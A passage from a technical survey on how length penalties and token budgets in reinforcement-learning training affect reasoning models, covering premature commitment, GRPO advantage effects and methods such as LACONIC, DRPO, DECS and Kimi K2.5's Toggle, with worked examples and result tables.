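Switching to another line of reasoning can also be the right choice. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked which lines could still lead to a solution as Qwen3-8B worked on puzzles. A common method detects underthinking by looking for words such as "alternatively", but half of the steps it flagged left a line that could no longer succeed. Even when the model left a line that could have succeeded, it usually reached the answer anyway, after spending extra tokens. Answers that contradicted the model's own results or the task were much more closely associated with failure.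 Li and colleagues call this "premature finalization", but the model may have failed to use results it already had rather than stopped before finding them.

Giving up on a problem can be sensible. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) gives a model three mathematics problems with 1,024 tokens for all of them, and lets it answer "NA" to any that seem too difficult. Suppose the first problem takes 900 tokens for a 5% chance of success, and the other two take 400 tokens each for a 90% chance. A model that skips the first would average 1.8 right answers, while one that attempts it would have too few tokens left for the others and average only 0.05. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, calling a commitment premature only if the agent makes it before gathering or using evidence that would change its path.

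### How a reward for brevity could cause it

Qu and colleagues state their argument in a few sentences. It has four steps:

1. On hard problems, a model often has to explore before it finds an approach that works, and the exploration may not improve its forced answers at first.
2. A reward for using the fewest tokens makes that exploration costly from the start.
3. Rollouts that answer early can then earn more on average than rollouts that explore, so training makes early answers more probable.
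4. The habit persists after training, even when the deployment budget leaves room to explore.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem if it answers after 500 tokens, and a 60% chance if it answers after 12,000. The reward is 1 for a right answer, minus a fixed penalty for every thousand tokens.

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Expected reward at 500 tokens | Expected reward at 12,000 tokens |
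|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, persisting is clearly better. At 0.05, guessing has the higher expected reward, even though the guess is wrong 19 times out of 20. The two strategies break even at (0.60 − 0.05)/11.5, or about 0.048. Persisting is better below that point, so the third step of the argument depends on the size of the penalty.

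Training may still fail to find the better strategy. Suppose the chance of success is only 6% at 4,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, answering at that point gives an expected reward of 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, compared with 0.04 for answering at 500 tokens. If the model's rollouts all fall between 500 and 4,000 tokens, training will favor the shortest ones, and the model may never produce the 12,000-token attempts that would give an expected reward of 0.36.

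*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the general condition. If $\text{Acc}(L)$ is accuracy at length $L$ and $\lambda$ is the price per token, the length with the highest reward satisfies

$$\frac{d\,\text{Acc}(L)}{dL} = \lambda$$

The model stops where one more token raises accuracy by exactly $\lambda$, the penalty per token, so it stops while accuracy is still rising. The resulting loss of accuracy follows from the penalty and may be small. The larger danger comes from problems where accuracy is flat at first and climbs later. On these problems, each early token also adds less than $\lambda$, so training can settle on short responses.

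A penalty on every token also changes what a model learns from failure. Under a plain outcome reward, a group in which every rollout is wrong has no effect on GRPO. With the penalty, the shortest wrong answer earns the most and training reinforces it. (Some penalties apply only to right answers, which avoids this.)

### One price for easy and hard problems

A penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens would work well if the model could recognize hard problems. Suppose it answers an easy problem correctly 90% of the time after 500 tokens and does no better after 12,000. Continuing would add 0.23 to the penalty without improving accuracy, so the model would learn to stop early on easy problems and keep reasoning on hard ones.

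Now suppose one problem in five is hard, and easy and hard problems look the same after 500 tokens, so the model has to treat them all alike. Its average accuracy is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 90% = 73% if it always stops at 500 tokens, and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84% if it always continues to 12,000.

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Always stop at 500 | Always continue to 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
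| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

No single token penalty leads the model to reason at length on hard problems and answer easy ones quickly. Above a penalty of about 0.0096, the model does best by guessing on every problem, and below that, it does best by reasoning at length on all of them.

The model could do better by reasoning until it can tell whether a problem is easy or hard. If that took 2,000 tokens, and it then stopped on easy problems and continued on hard ones, it would earn 0.76 on average with a token penalty of 0.02, more than with either fixed strategy. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested how early a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. After four tokens, the classifier scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After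 32 tokens, the gap was wider. Good predictions took longer on hard problems, where stopping too soon would do the most harm.

Another option is to penalize extra tokens more heavily on training problems that the model usually solves, as *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) did. This halved the token use of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a significant loss of accuracy, and gave higher accuracy on the hardest problems than a uniform penalty did. But the solve rate is used only during training, so in use the model still has to estimate difficulty from the problem and its own working.

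### The length penalty on DeepScaleR

Qu and colleagues tried a length penalty on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained it further on 919 AIME problems from 1989 to 2023 and tested it with a 16,000-token limit and 20 samples per problem. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before further training | Outcome reward only | With a length penalty |
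|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 40.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 30.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 77.3 |
| Minerva | 24.6 | 24.7 | 23.0 |
| MATH-500 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Average | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on every benchmark. On AIME 2025, the model scored 6.4 points lower than before training and 9.0 points lower than the version trained on the outcome reward alone. Responses to the test problems had averaged about 8,000 tokens before training, and the penalty shortened them, so the model usually had room to continue.

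The result fits the argument, but the losses don't follow difficulty very well. The model lost 5.7 points on AMC 2023, where it had been right 83% of the time, and only 2.5 on the harder AIME 2024. If the penalty hurt mainly by discouraging exploration on hard problems, the larger loss should have been on AIME 2024. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model stops too soon or reasons less well.

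### Forced answers on easy and hard problems

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to choose among four options at successive points in their reasoning, and compared each choice with the model's final answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced choices usually matched the final answer from the beginning. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, agreement began near chance and rose gradually. These results suggest that stopping early changes far more answers on hard questions, though they measure agreement with the model's own final answer, which may be wrong.

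*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) compares the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B with that of Concise-9B, a version trained to reason more briefly. The hard set has 1,276 problems from mathematics competitions, hard parts of the MATH dataset and graduate-level subjects. The easier set has 2,275 problems in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and programming. If a model hadn't finished at a given budget, Lorup used its latest forced answer. The figures are accuracy in percent.

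| Reasoning tokens, approximately | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, Qwen3.5-9B | 56.7 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 73.2 | 75.7 |
| Hard set, Concise-9B | 55.6 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Easier set, Qwen3.5-9B | 77.8 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| Easier set, Concise-9B | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 |

Between 8,000 and 80,000 tokens, the original model gained 14.0 points on the hard set and 3.1 on the easier one, so stopping at 8,000 would lose many more points on hard problems. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* notes that averages at large budgets are biased when they include only the harder problems still running. Lorup avoids this bias by counting every problem at every budget.

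Average accuracy on the hard set rises steadily, so the curves lack the long flat stretch that most encourages early stopping. Individual problems may still have one. If a model finds the key idea at 3,000 tokens on one problem and at 20,000 on another, accuracy on each jumps at a different point, and the average over many such problems rises smoothly.

Longer reasoning helps on some hard problems, but it can also waste many tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that between 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 came after the model last changed its answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that some AIME traces never converged on an answer, and that more tokens didn't help. In the paper's tests, 256 reasoning tokens were enough for convergence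 on GSM8K and MATH-500, but no budget was enough on AIME.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported a pattern that looks like premature commitment. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

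The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but then began to use fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero. They were mostly still well below their token limits, which were 64,000 for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The drop in token use was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues also found in Claude's traces that, on large puzzles, the model often fixed on an early wrong solution and used its remaining tokens without recovering.

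In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so models were correct to give up on those versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move, at roughly 10 tokens each, so 64,000 tokens were enough for 12 disks but not for 13. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

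But output limits don't explain the whole result. Most models failed before nine disks, and even the nine-disk list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the Tower of Hanoi, which is always solvable, and reported no truncated responses. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still reached the limit of their ability at about seven or eight disks.

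For this to be premature commitment, more reasoning would have to help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the opposite reading, in which the models reduced their effort because they recognized that they couldn't finish. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm didn't help either, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps. Small error rates matter in long lists. If each of 10,000 tokens has a 99.9% chance of being right and the model can't correct mistakes, the chance of a perfect list is

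$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0045\%$$

A model in that position loses very little by stopping. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar collapses on other puzzles, with some responses ending early, but cautions that they mean models' reasoning becomes unreliable, not that it stops. Shojaee and colleagues didn't compare models trained with different rewards, so their results can't show that a reward for brevity caused the drop in effort.

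Newer models show the same drop on some tasks. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest problems and 73,900 on the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed similar declines. But Kimi K2.6's token use rose from 59,200 on the easiest problems to 64,100 on the hardest, counting all its attempts.

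Low token use can also be a sign of skill. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, and models that used more reasoning tokens tended to do worse. GPT-6 Astra did best and used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32.0% of the time.

### Lost ability or early stopping?

When a model becomes less accurate after training for brevity, it may have learned to stop too soon. It may also have become worse at reasoning, for example because the training was unstable or covered too narrow a set of problems. *DLER* (2025) suggests that poor training may have caused some of the accuracy losses in earlier work. It used one of the simplest length penalties, which gives no reward to any response over a fixed limit, and improved the rest of the training recipe. This recovered all the lost accuracy while still making responses more than 70% shorter.

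A researcher can decide by giving the shortened model a larger budget and seeing whether the model uses it. If the model stops as early as before, the researcher can make it continue.

| Result with a larger budget | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model reasons for longer and catches up with the original | The old limit was interrupting it |
| It reasons for longer but stays behind | Lost ability |
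| It stops early, but catches up when made to continue | Premature commitment |
| It stops early and stays behind when made to continue | Lost ability, or a bad method of continuing |

The last result is ambiguous because appending "Wait" can make a model reconsider a correct answer, and a model trained on short traces may handle long ones badly.

Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiment with tight training budgets comes close to the first half of this test. When their model was allowed far more tokens than in training, it left most of them unused and was much less accurate than the original model. But it did much better than the original under a tight limit, so it hadn't lost its general ability in mathematics. The researchers didn't make the model keep reasoning after it stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could still solve problems that need long reasoning.

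DeepScaleR's developers trained it first with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which shortened its responses, and then with a limit of 16,000. Qu and colleagues took the version from the end of the first stage and made it continue reasoning up to 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy, averaged over all budgets up to that point, was similar to that of the version trained with the larger limit, so the tight limit apparently hadn't destroyed its ability to use more tokens. But the early version was more accurate at small budgets, so the average could hide a deficit at the largest ones.

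Lorup's comparison is the most informative, although he shortened the model's solutions without a length penalty. In each of two rounds, he sampled four solutions per problem, kept the two shortest correct ones, and trained the model mainly to imitate them. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the resulting model, Concise-9B, solved only 4 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original. Lorup then let every trace that had hit this limit continue to 80,000 tokens. The original solved an additional 32 problems and Concise-9B an additional 11, which widened the gap to 25, with a 95% interval from 1 to 49. Competition mathematics accounted for 15 of the 25.

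A general loss of ability doesn't explain this well, because Concise-9B had learned to reach some answers sooner as well as to stop sooner. When Lorup took the original model's answers at the lengths where Concise-9B stopped, 866 were right, compared with 930 of Concise-9B's.

Early stopping better explains the results on the competition problems. Concise-9B finished 209 of the 279 within 32,000 tokens, while the original finished 155. Judging by Lorup's accuracy figures, about 28 of Concise-9B's finished answers were wrong, compared with about 11 of the original's. Concise-9B probably gave some of the additional wrong answers on problems that the original was still working on and later solved. But Lorup extended only the traces that had hit the limit. Making Concise-9B continue from its wrong answers would test directly whether it had committed to them too soon.

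## Length penalties and budget limits in training

The most direct way to shorten reasoning traces is to change the training reward, either by subtracting a penalty for length or by giving no credit to responses that exceed a limit. Most experiments with such rewards produce shorter responses, but the loss in accuracy varies widely, partly because of how the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages.

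### A penalty on long correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only correct answers. A correct rollout of $L$ tokens earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)$$

and a wrong one earns 0. Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct rollouts on the same problem. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct rollout of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95.

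The formula compares each rollout only with others on the same problem, so a hard problem doesn't incur a larger penalty just because it needs a long solution. The penalty also can't exceed $\alpha$, so a long correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Guessing is therefore much less attractive than under a penalty on every token. In the earlier example, a model solves a problem 5% of the time after 500 tokens and 60% of the time after 12,000, and a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens made the early guess the better choice. With the capped penalty and $\alpha = 0.4$, continuing to 12,000 tokens earns at least 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36 on average, and guessing earns at most 0.05.

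Arora and Zanette prove that an ideal model trained on this reward would still answer every problem correctly. The proof assumes that the model can produce a correct answer to every problem, and that training can give each response any probability. Correct answers always earn something and wrong ones earn nothing, so the ideal model never gives a wrong one. Real models have to search for their answers, and the proof doesn't cover how the reward affects that search.

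The incentive to be brief doesn't weaken as rollouts get shorter. If every correct rollout became half as long, each would receive the same penalty as before, and the shorter ones would still earn more.

The researchers trained two R1-distilled models on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. The table gives the average token count and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

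| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 / 92.6% | 4,044 / 93.3% | 13,173 / 55.7% |
| No penalty (α = 0) | 1,346 / 93.6% | 3,340 / 92.7% | 11,725 / 53.7% |
| α = 0.05 | 943 / 92.7% | 3,259 / 92.3% | 10,768 / 56.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 813 / 91.7% | 2,824 / 92.1% | 10,893 / 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 / 88.9% | 1,978 / 88.3% | 9,209 / 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106 / 82.3% | 1,719 / 83.3% | 9,832 / 51.3% |

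With $\alpha = 0.1$, the model used half as many tokens on GSM8K and 30% fewer on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each. Training without any penalty produced more than half of the reduction in tokens on MATH-500. Arora and Zanette suggest this happened because the models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. The AIME scores come from 30 problems with ten attempts each, and they vary too irregularly to show the effect of a small penalty.

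The heaviest penalty lowered accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only 4.4 on AIME, the hardest of the three. It also removed 93% of the tokens on GSM8K, 57% on MATH-500 and 25% on AIME, so the model lost the most accuracy where it lost the most reasoning. This suggests that the penalty didn't mainly make the model give up on hard problems, since accuracy should then have fallen most on AIME. Arora and Zanette think that responses shrank too quickly at this setting for the model to adapt.

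Correctness-only training can also add useful tokens. Training without a penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.3% to 85.8%, while its responses grew from 676 to 1,283 tokens. With a light penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$), the model kept most of that gain with almost no extra length, reaching 83.2% with 688 tokens.

### Hard limits

A hard limit gives full credit to a correct answer of at most $B$ tokens and none to a longer one. According to *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025), ThinkPrune, one such method, cuts off rollouts at a fixed token budget during training.

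A tight limit at the start of training leaves few successful rollouts to learn from, so some developers lower the limit gradually. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) reduces the token budget from 256 to 87, multiplying it by the same factor each time. With three reductions, the budgets would be 256, 179, 125 and 87. On GSM8K, models trained this way were more accurate and used fewer tokens than models trained with a budget of 87 throughout. A likely reason is that the model first learns to solve the problems and then to write less.

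### A price that adjusts during training

A developer usually knows how many tokens a model should use, but not what penalty will achieve it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the developer set an average token budget $B$, and the training program finds the penalty. Each rollout earns

$$r - \lambda \max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is the current price of exceeding the budget. After each training step, the program compares the batch's average length $\bar{L}$ with the budget and updates the price:

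$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right)$$

The penalty weight stays between zero and a fixed maximum. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a weight of 0.2, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget and earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the batch also averages 3,000 tokens and $\eta$ is 0.002, the weight rises by 0.001. The weight falls when responses average less than 2,000 tokens, and if it reaches zero, the reward depends only on correctness.

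Rollouts within the budget $B$ incur no penalty. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues penalized every token instead, responses collapsed early in training to extremely short, degenerate text. If the longest possible rollout has $L_{\max}$ tokens, keeping the penalty weight below $B/(L_{\max}-B)$ ensures that a correct answer always receives a higher reward than a wrong one.

Training capped each DeepScaleR-1.5B rollout at 4,000 tokens, and testing raised the cap to 32,000. The table gives average tokens and accuracy for the paper's method and three others. The last column also includes Minerva and OlympiadBench.

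| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,140 / 38.8% | 3,019 / 85.9% | 5,176 / 51.1% |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 6,122 / 29.6% | 1,767 / 85.3% | 3,484 / 48.4% |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 6,440 / 32.7% | 1,585 / 82.0% | 3,277 / 47.2% |
| ThinkPrune | 4,598 / 35.0% | 1,802 / 84.2% | 2,819 / 49.7% |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 3,976 / 34.8% | 1,556 / 85.6% | 2,462 / 50.3% |
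| LACONIC, B = 1,000 | 2,665 / 28.1% | 1,049 / 83.8% | 1,643 / 47.1% |

With the larger budget, LACONIC more than halved the average response length and lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the loss was concentrated on the hardest problems. With the smaller budget, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on MATH and 10.6 on AIME, although the model could have used 32,000 tokens on each problem. The budget applies to the average over all problems, so a model can use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. The model wrote longer answers to AIME problems, but they were apparently still too short.

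Premature commitment would produce this pattern. But the cap on rollouts may be partly responsible, because ordinary GRPO with the same cap and no penalty also lost 9.2 points on AIME.

### How group comparison changes a penalty

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for rollouts on the same problem, so a length penalty can leave a correct rollout with a below-average reward. Suppose three correct rollouts earn 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 after the penalty, and a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.55, which is more than the longest correct rollout earns.

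| Rollout | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | +1.17 |
| Correct, medium | 1 | +0.58 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| Correct, long | 1 | +0.58 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.43 |

A length penalty can lead training to make a long correct rollout less probable. If only long attempts solve a certain problem, the penalty can push the model away from them.

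In *DRPO* (ICLR 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this as the root cause of the accuracy lost to length penalties. They calculated the advantages that six published reward designs would give to the same ten rollouts, eight correct and two wrong. The designs are Arora and Zanette's penalty, Xiang and colleagues' penalty, HAPO, L1-Max, ShorterBetter and LASER-D. The table shows the advantages for the longest correct rollout (6,400 tokens) and one of the wrong rollouts (1,200 tokens).

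| Reward design | Treatment of length | Advantage, long correct rollout | Advantage, short wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | penalty relative to other correct rollouts | −0.02 | −0.72 |
| Xiang and colleagues | price per token, higher on problems the model usually solves | −0.32 | −1.9 |
| HAPO | comparison with the shortest correct answer so far | −0.1 | −1.12 |
| L1-Max | less credit near and beyond a limit given in the prompt | −1.48 | −1.48 |
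| ShorterBetter | penalty for distance from the shortest correct rollout | −2.53 | −0.28 |
| LASER-D | bonus for staying within a target length | −0.25 | −1.94 |

ShorterBetter gives the long correct rollout a much lower reward than the wrong one. The shortest correct rollout has 1,200 tokens, and at this setting a correct rollout earns 2 minus 0.001 for each token by which its length differs from 1,200. The 6,400-token rollout earns 2 − 5.2 = −3.2, while the wrong rollout, which has 1,200 tokens, earns 0.

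How often this happens depends on the size of the penalty. If wrong answers earn 0, a correct rollout gets a negative advantage when

$$\text{its reward} < p \times \text{average reward of the correct rollouts}$$

where $p$ is the share of rollouts that are correct. Li, Chen and colleagues' main illustration uses Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 1$, which is outside the range it allows and far above the 0.05 to 0.4 that Arora and Zanette tested. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and eight rollouts, a correct one can get a negative advantage only if all eight are correct. At light settings, then, this problem affects easy questions much more than hard ones.

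On those easy questions, a different part of the GRPO formula causes trouble. When every rollout is correct, length is the only thing that distinguishes their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Two correct rollouts that earn 0.9 and 0.7 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two that earn 0.999 and 0.997. Arora and Zanette derive a similar result for rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, where the shortest rollout gets

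$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. Under an outcome reward, a group like this has no effect on training. With even a tiny penalty, it can push as hard for brevity as other groups push for correctness. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so their method subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and leaves out the division.

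### Comparing correct answers only with each other

DRPO, short for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, never gives a correct rollout a negative signal. It raises the probability of every correct rollout, by an amount that depends on a weight, and separately lowers the probability of wrong ones regardless of length. The weight of a correct rollout $o$ is

$$w(o) = \frac{e^{\ell(o)/\lambda}}{\text{average of } e^{\ell/\lambda} \text{ over the correct rollouts}}, \qquad \ell(o) = 1 - \frac{|o|}{C}$$

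where $|o|$ is its length and $C$ is the maximum length. A smaller $\lambda$ favors short answers more strongly. (It isn't a price, as in LACONIC.) These are the weights for three correct rollouts when $C$ is 8,000:

| Tokens | λ very large | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The 4,000-token rollout loses most of its influence, but training still reinforces it.

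On GSM8K, DRPO shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356, with a 1.1% relative loss of accuracy. Across four mathematics benchmarks, it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's token use by 51%, with a 2.6% relative loss of accuracy. When Li, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's penalty instead, a strong setting cut token use by 38%, with a 7.1% relative loss of accuracy. The baseline for all these figures is the same training without the length reward.

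Some of DRPO's lead comes from a stronger starting point. It builds on DisCO, an algorithm the same group developed as an alternative to GRPO. The reported drops in score imply that the 7-billion-parameter model trained with DisCO alone scored about 73%, while the starting point for Arora and Zanette's penalty was about 70%.

Models trained with DRPO also lost accuracy on hard problems. The researchers score each model by subtracting ten times the relative loss of accuracy from the fraction of tokens saved. On AIME, the smaller model's score was negative at all three strengths they tried. At the strongest, it was −0.729, so the model lost at least 7% of its accuracy. Negative advantages for correct answers therefore can't be the whole explanation. Weighting short solutions more heavily may be enough to make a model search less, even if training never actively discourages long ones.

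### Penalizing only the text after the answer

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling*, also presented at ICLR 2026, trace the losses to a mismatch: the penalty applies to a whole rollout, but only some of its tokens are redundant. Suppose a model produces two correct rollouts on an easy problem:

| Rollout | Tokens up to the first correct answer | Tokens after it | Advantage |
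|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | +1 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 500 | −1 |

Both rollouts contain 500 tokens of rechecking. Training reinforces the rechecking in the first because that rollout happens to be shorter. It also discourages the 2,500 tokens of reasoning that led the second rollout to its answer.

Jiang and colleagues analyze what happens when training discourages long correct rollouts or rewards short ones. Discouraging long correct rollouts makes words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less probable, although these words often begin a useful change of approach. This effect outweighs the rest of training once the share of fully solved problems in a batch, multiplied by the spread of their rollout lengths, passes a threshold. Rewarding short rollouts doesn't teach the model to stop at the correct answer, because the first token after that answer still gets a positive signal on average.

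They also assume that correct rollouts always have positive advantages when some rollouts in the group are wrong, which contradicts Li, Chen and colleagues' example. The assumption holds when the penalty is small enough, but with 16 rollouts and one wrong answer, a penalty of 0.1 can break it.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues supports the second part of the analysis. On selected AIME 2024 problems, adding a length penalty to GRPO hardly changed how often the model went back over its answer, but their Dynamic Rollout Editing, which trains on edited copies of correct rollouts, made it do so less often.

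Jiang and colleagues' method, DECS, rewards individual tokens. A small language model, which has the correct answer, reads the trace piece by piece and marks where that answer first appears. In a correct rollout, every token up to that point earns 1.1, as does the final reply. Each later reasoning token earns

$$1.0 - 0.1 \times \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L$ is the rollout's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum. Tokens in wrong rollouts earn nothing.

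The training program then compares rollouts at each token position. Suppose four rollouts are correct and, at the 800th token, three are still working toward an answer while the fourth is rechecking one. If the fourth rollout is half the maximum length, its reward at that position is 0.95, and the other three each get 1.1. The rechecking token then gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three tokens each get +0.58.

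DECS also controls how many easy problems go into each batch. It starts with few and adds more as the share of redundant text falls, because the remaining penalty then discourages useful words less.

The table gives average tokens and accuracy for two R1-distilled models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
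| None | 9,340 / 45.2% | 7,857 / 61.6% |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 6,814 / 49.2% | 6,929 / 63.9% |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 5,498 / 46.8% | 5,142 / 61.2% |
| ThinkPrune | 3,975 / 45.8% | 4,940 / 62.2% |
| DECS | 4,000 / 47.8% | 3,968 / 62.5% |

DECS cut tokens by 57% on one model and 49% on the other, and both models became more accurate than they were before training. But GRPO without a length penalty improved accuracy by about 1.4 points more than DECS did on each model.

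On the smaller model, ThinkPrune saved as many tokens as DECS but was two points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that on AIME 2024 a smaller share of ThinkPrune's remaining reasoning came before the first correct answer, which suggests that it had removed some useful reasoning. In an ablation of DECS, removing the token-level rewards added 1,111 tokens to the average response, and removing the control over easy problems lowered accuracy by 1.47 points.

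A model trained with DECS could also use a larger budget. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, its accuracy remained competitive with the original model's.

### Kimi K2.5 and length-overfitting

The Chinese company Moonshot AI previously trained models with a separate token budget for each problem, which made their reasoning more concise. But models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use additional tokens later to solve complex problems, and fell back on truncated patterns of reasoning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the company, calls this problem length-overfitting.

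The report gives no figures for this, but this is consistent with the lower accuracy in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiment with tight training budgets and in Qu and colleagues' training run with a length penalty.

Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, switches the limit on and off during training:

1. At the start of training, the program sets a budget for each problem, at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses. The budget then stays fixed.
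2. For a set number of steps, a correct answer earns credit only if it is within the budget. If the model's average accuracy on the problem is below a threshold, the budget doesn't apply and every correct answer earns credit.
3. For the same number of steps, the program lifts the budgets and rewards every correct answer up to the general token maximum.
4. The two phases then repeat.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model produces eight rollouts on a problem. Five are correct and within the budget, one is correct but too long, and two are wrong. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

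| Rollout | Limited phase | Unlimited phase | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within budget | +0.375 | +0.25 | +0.625 |
| Correct, over budget | −0.625 | +0.25 | −0.375 |
| Wrong | −0.625 | −0.75 | −1.375 |

In the limited phase, the long correct answer scores as low as a wrong one. The unlimited phase partly offsets this, so across both phases training discourages the long correct answer much less than a wrong one. If only two of the eight rollouts had been correct, accuracy would have been below the threshold and both would have received +0.75 in each phase, whatever their length. The limit therefore applies only to problems the model can already solve fairly reliably, where shortening its reasoning is least likely to make it answer incorrectly.

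Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It shortened outputs by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated verification and mechanical calculation became much less common. When the training problems covered only mathematics and programming, outputs were also shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with a marginal loss of accuracy.

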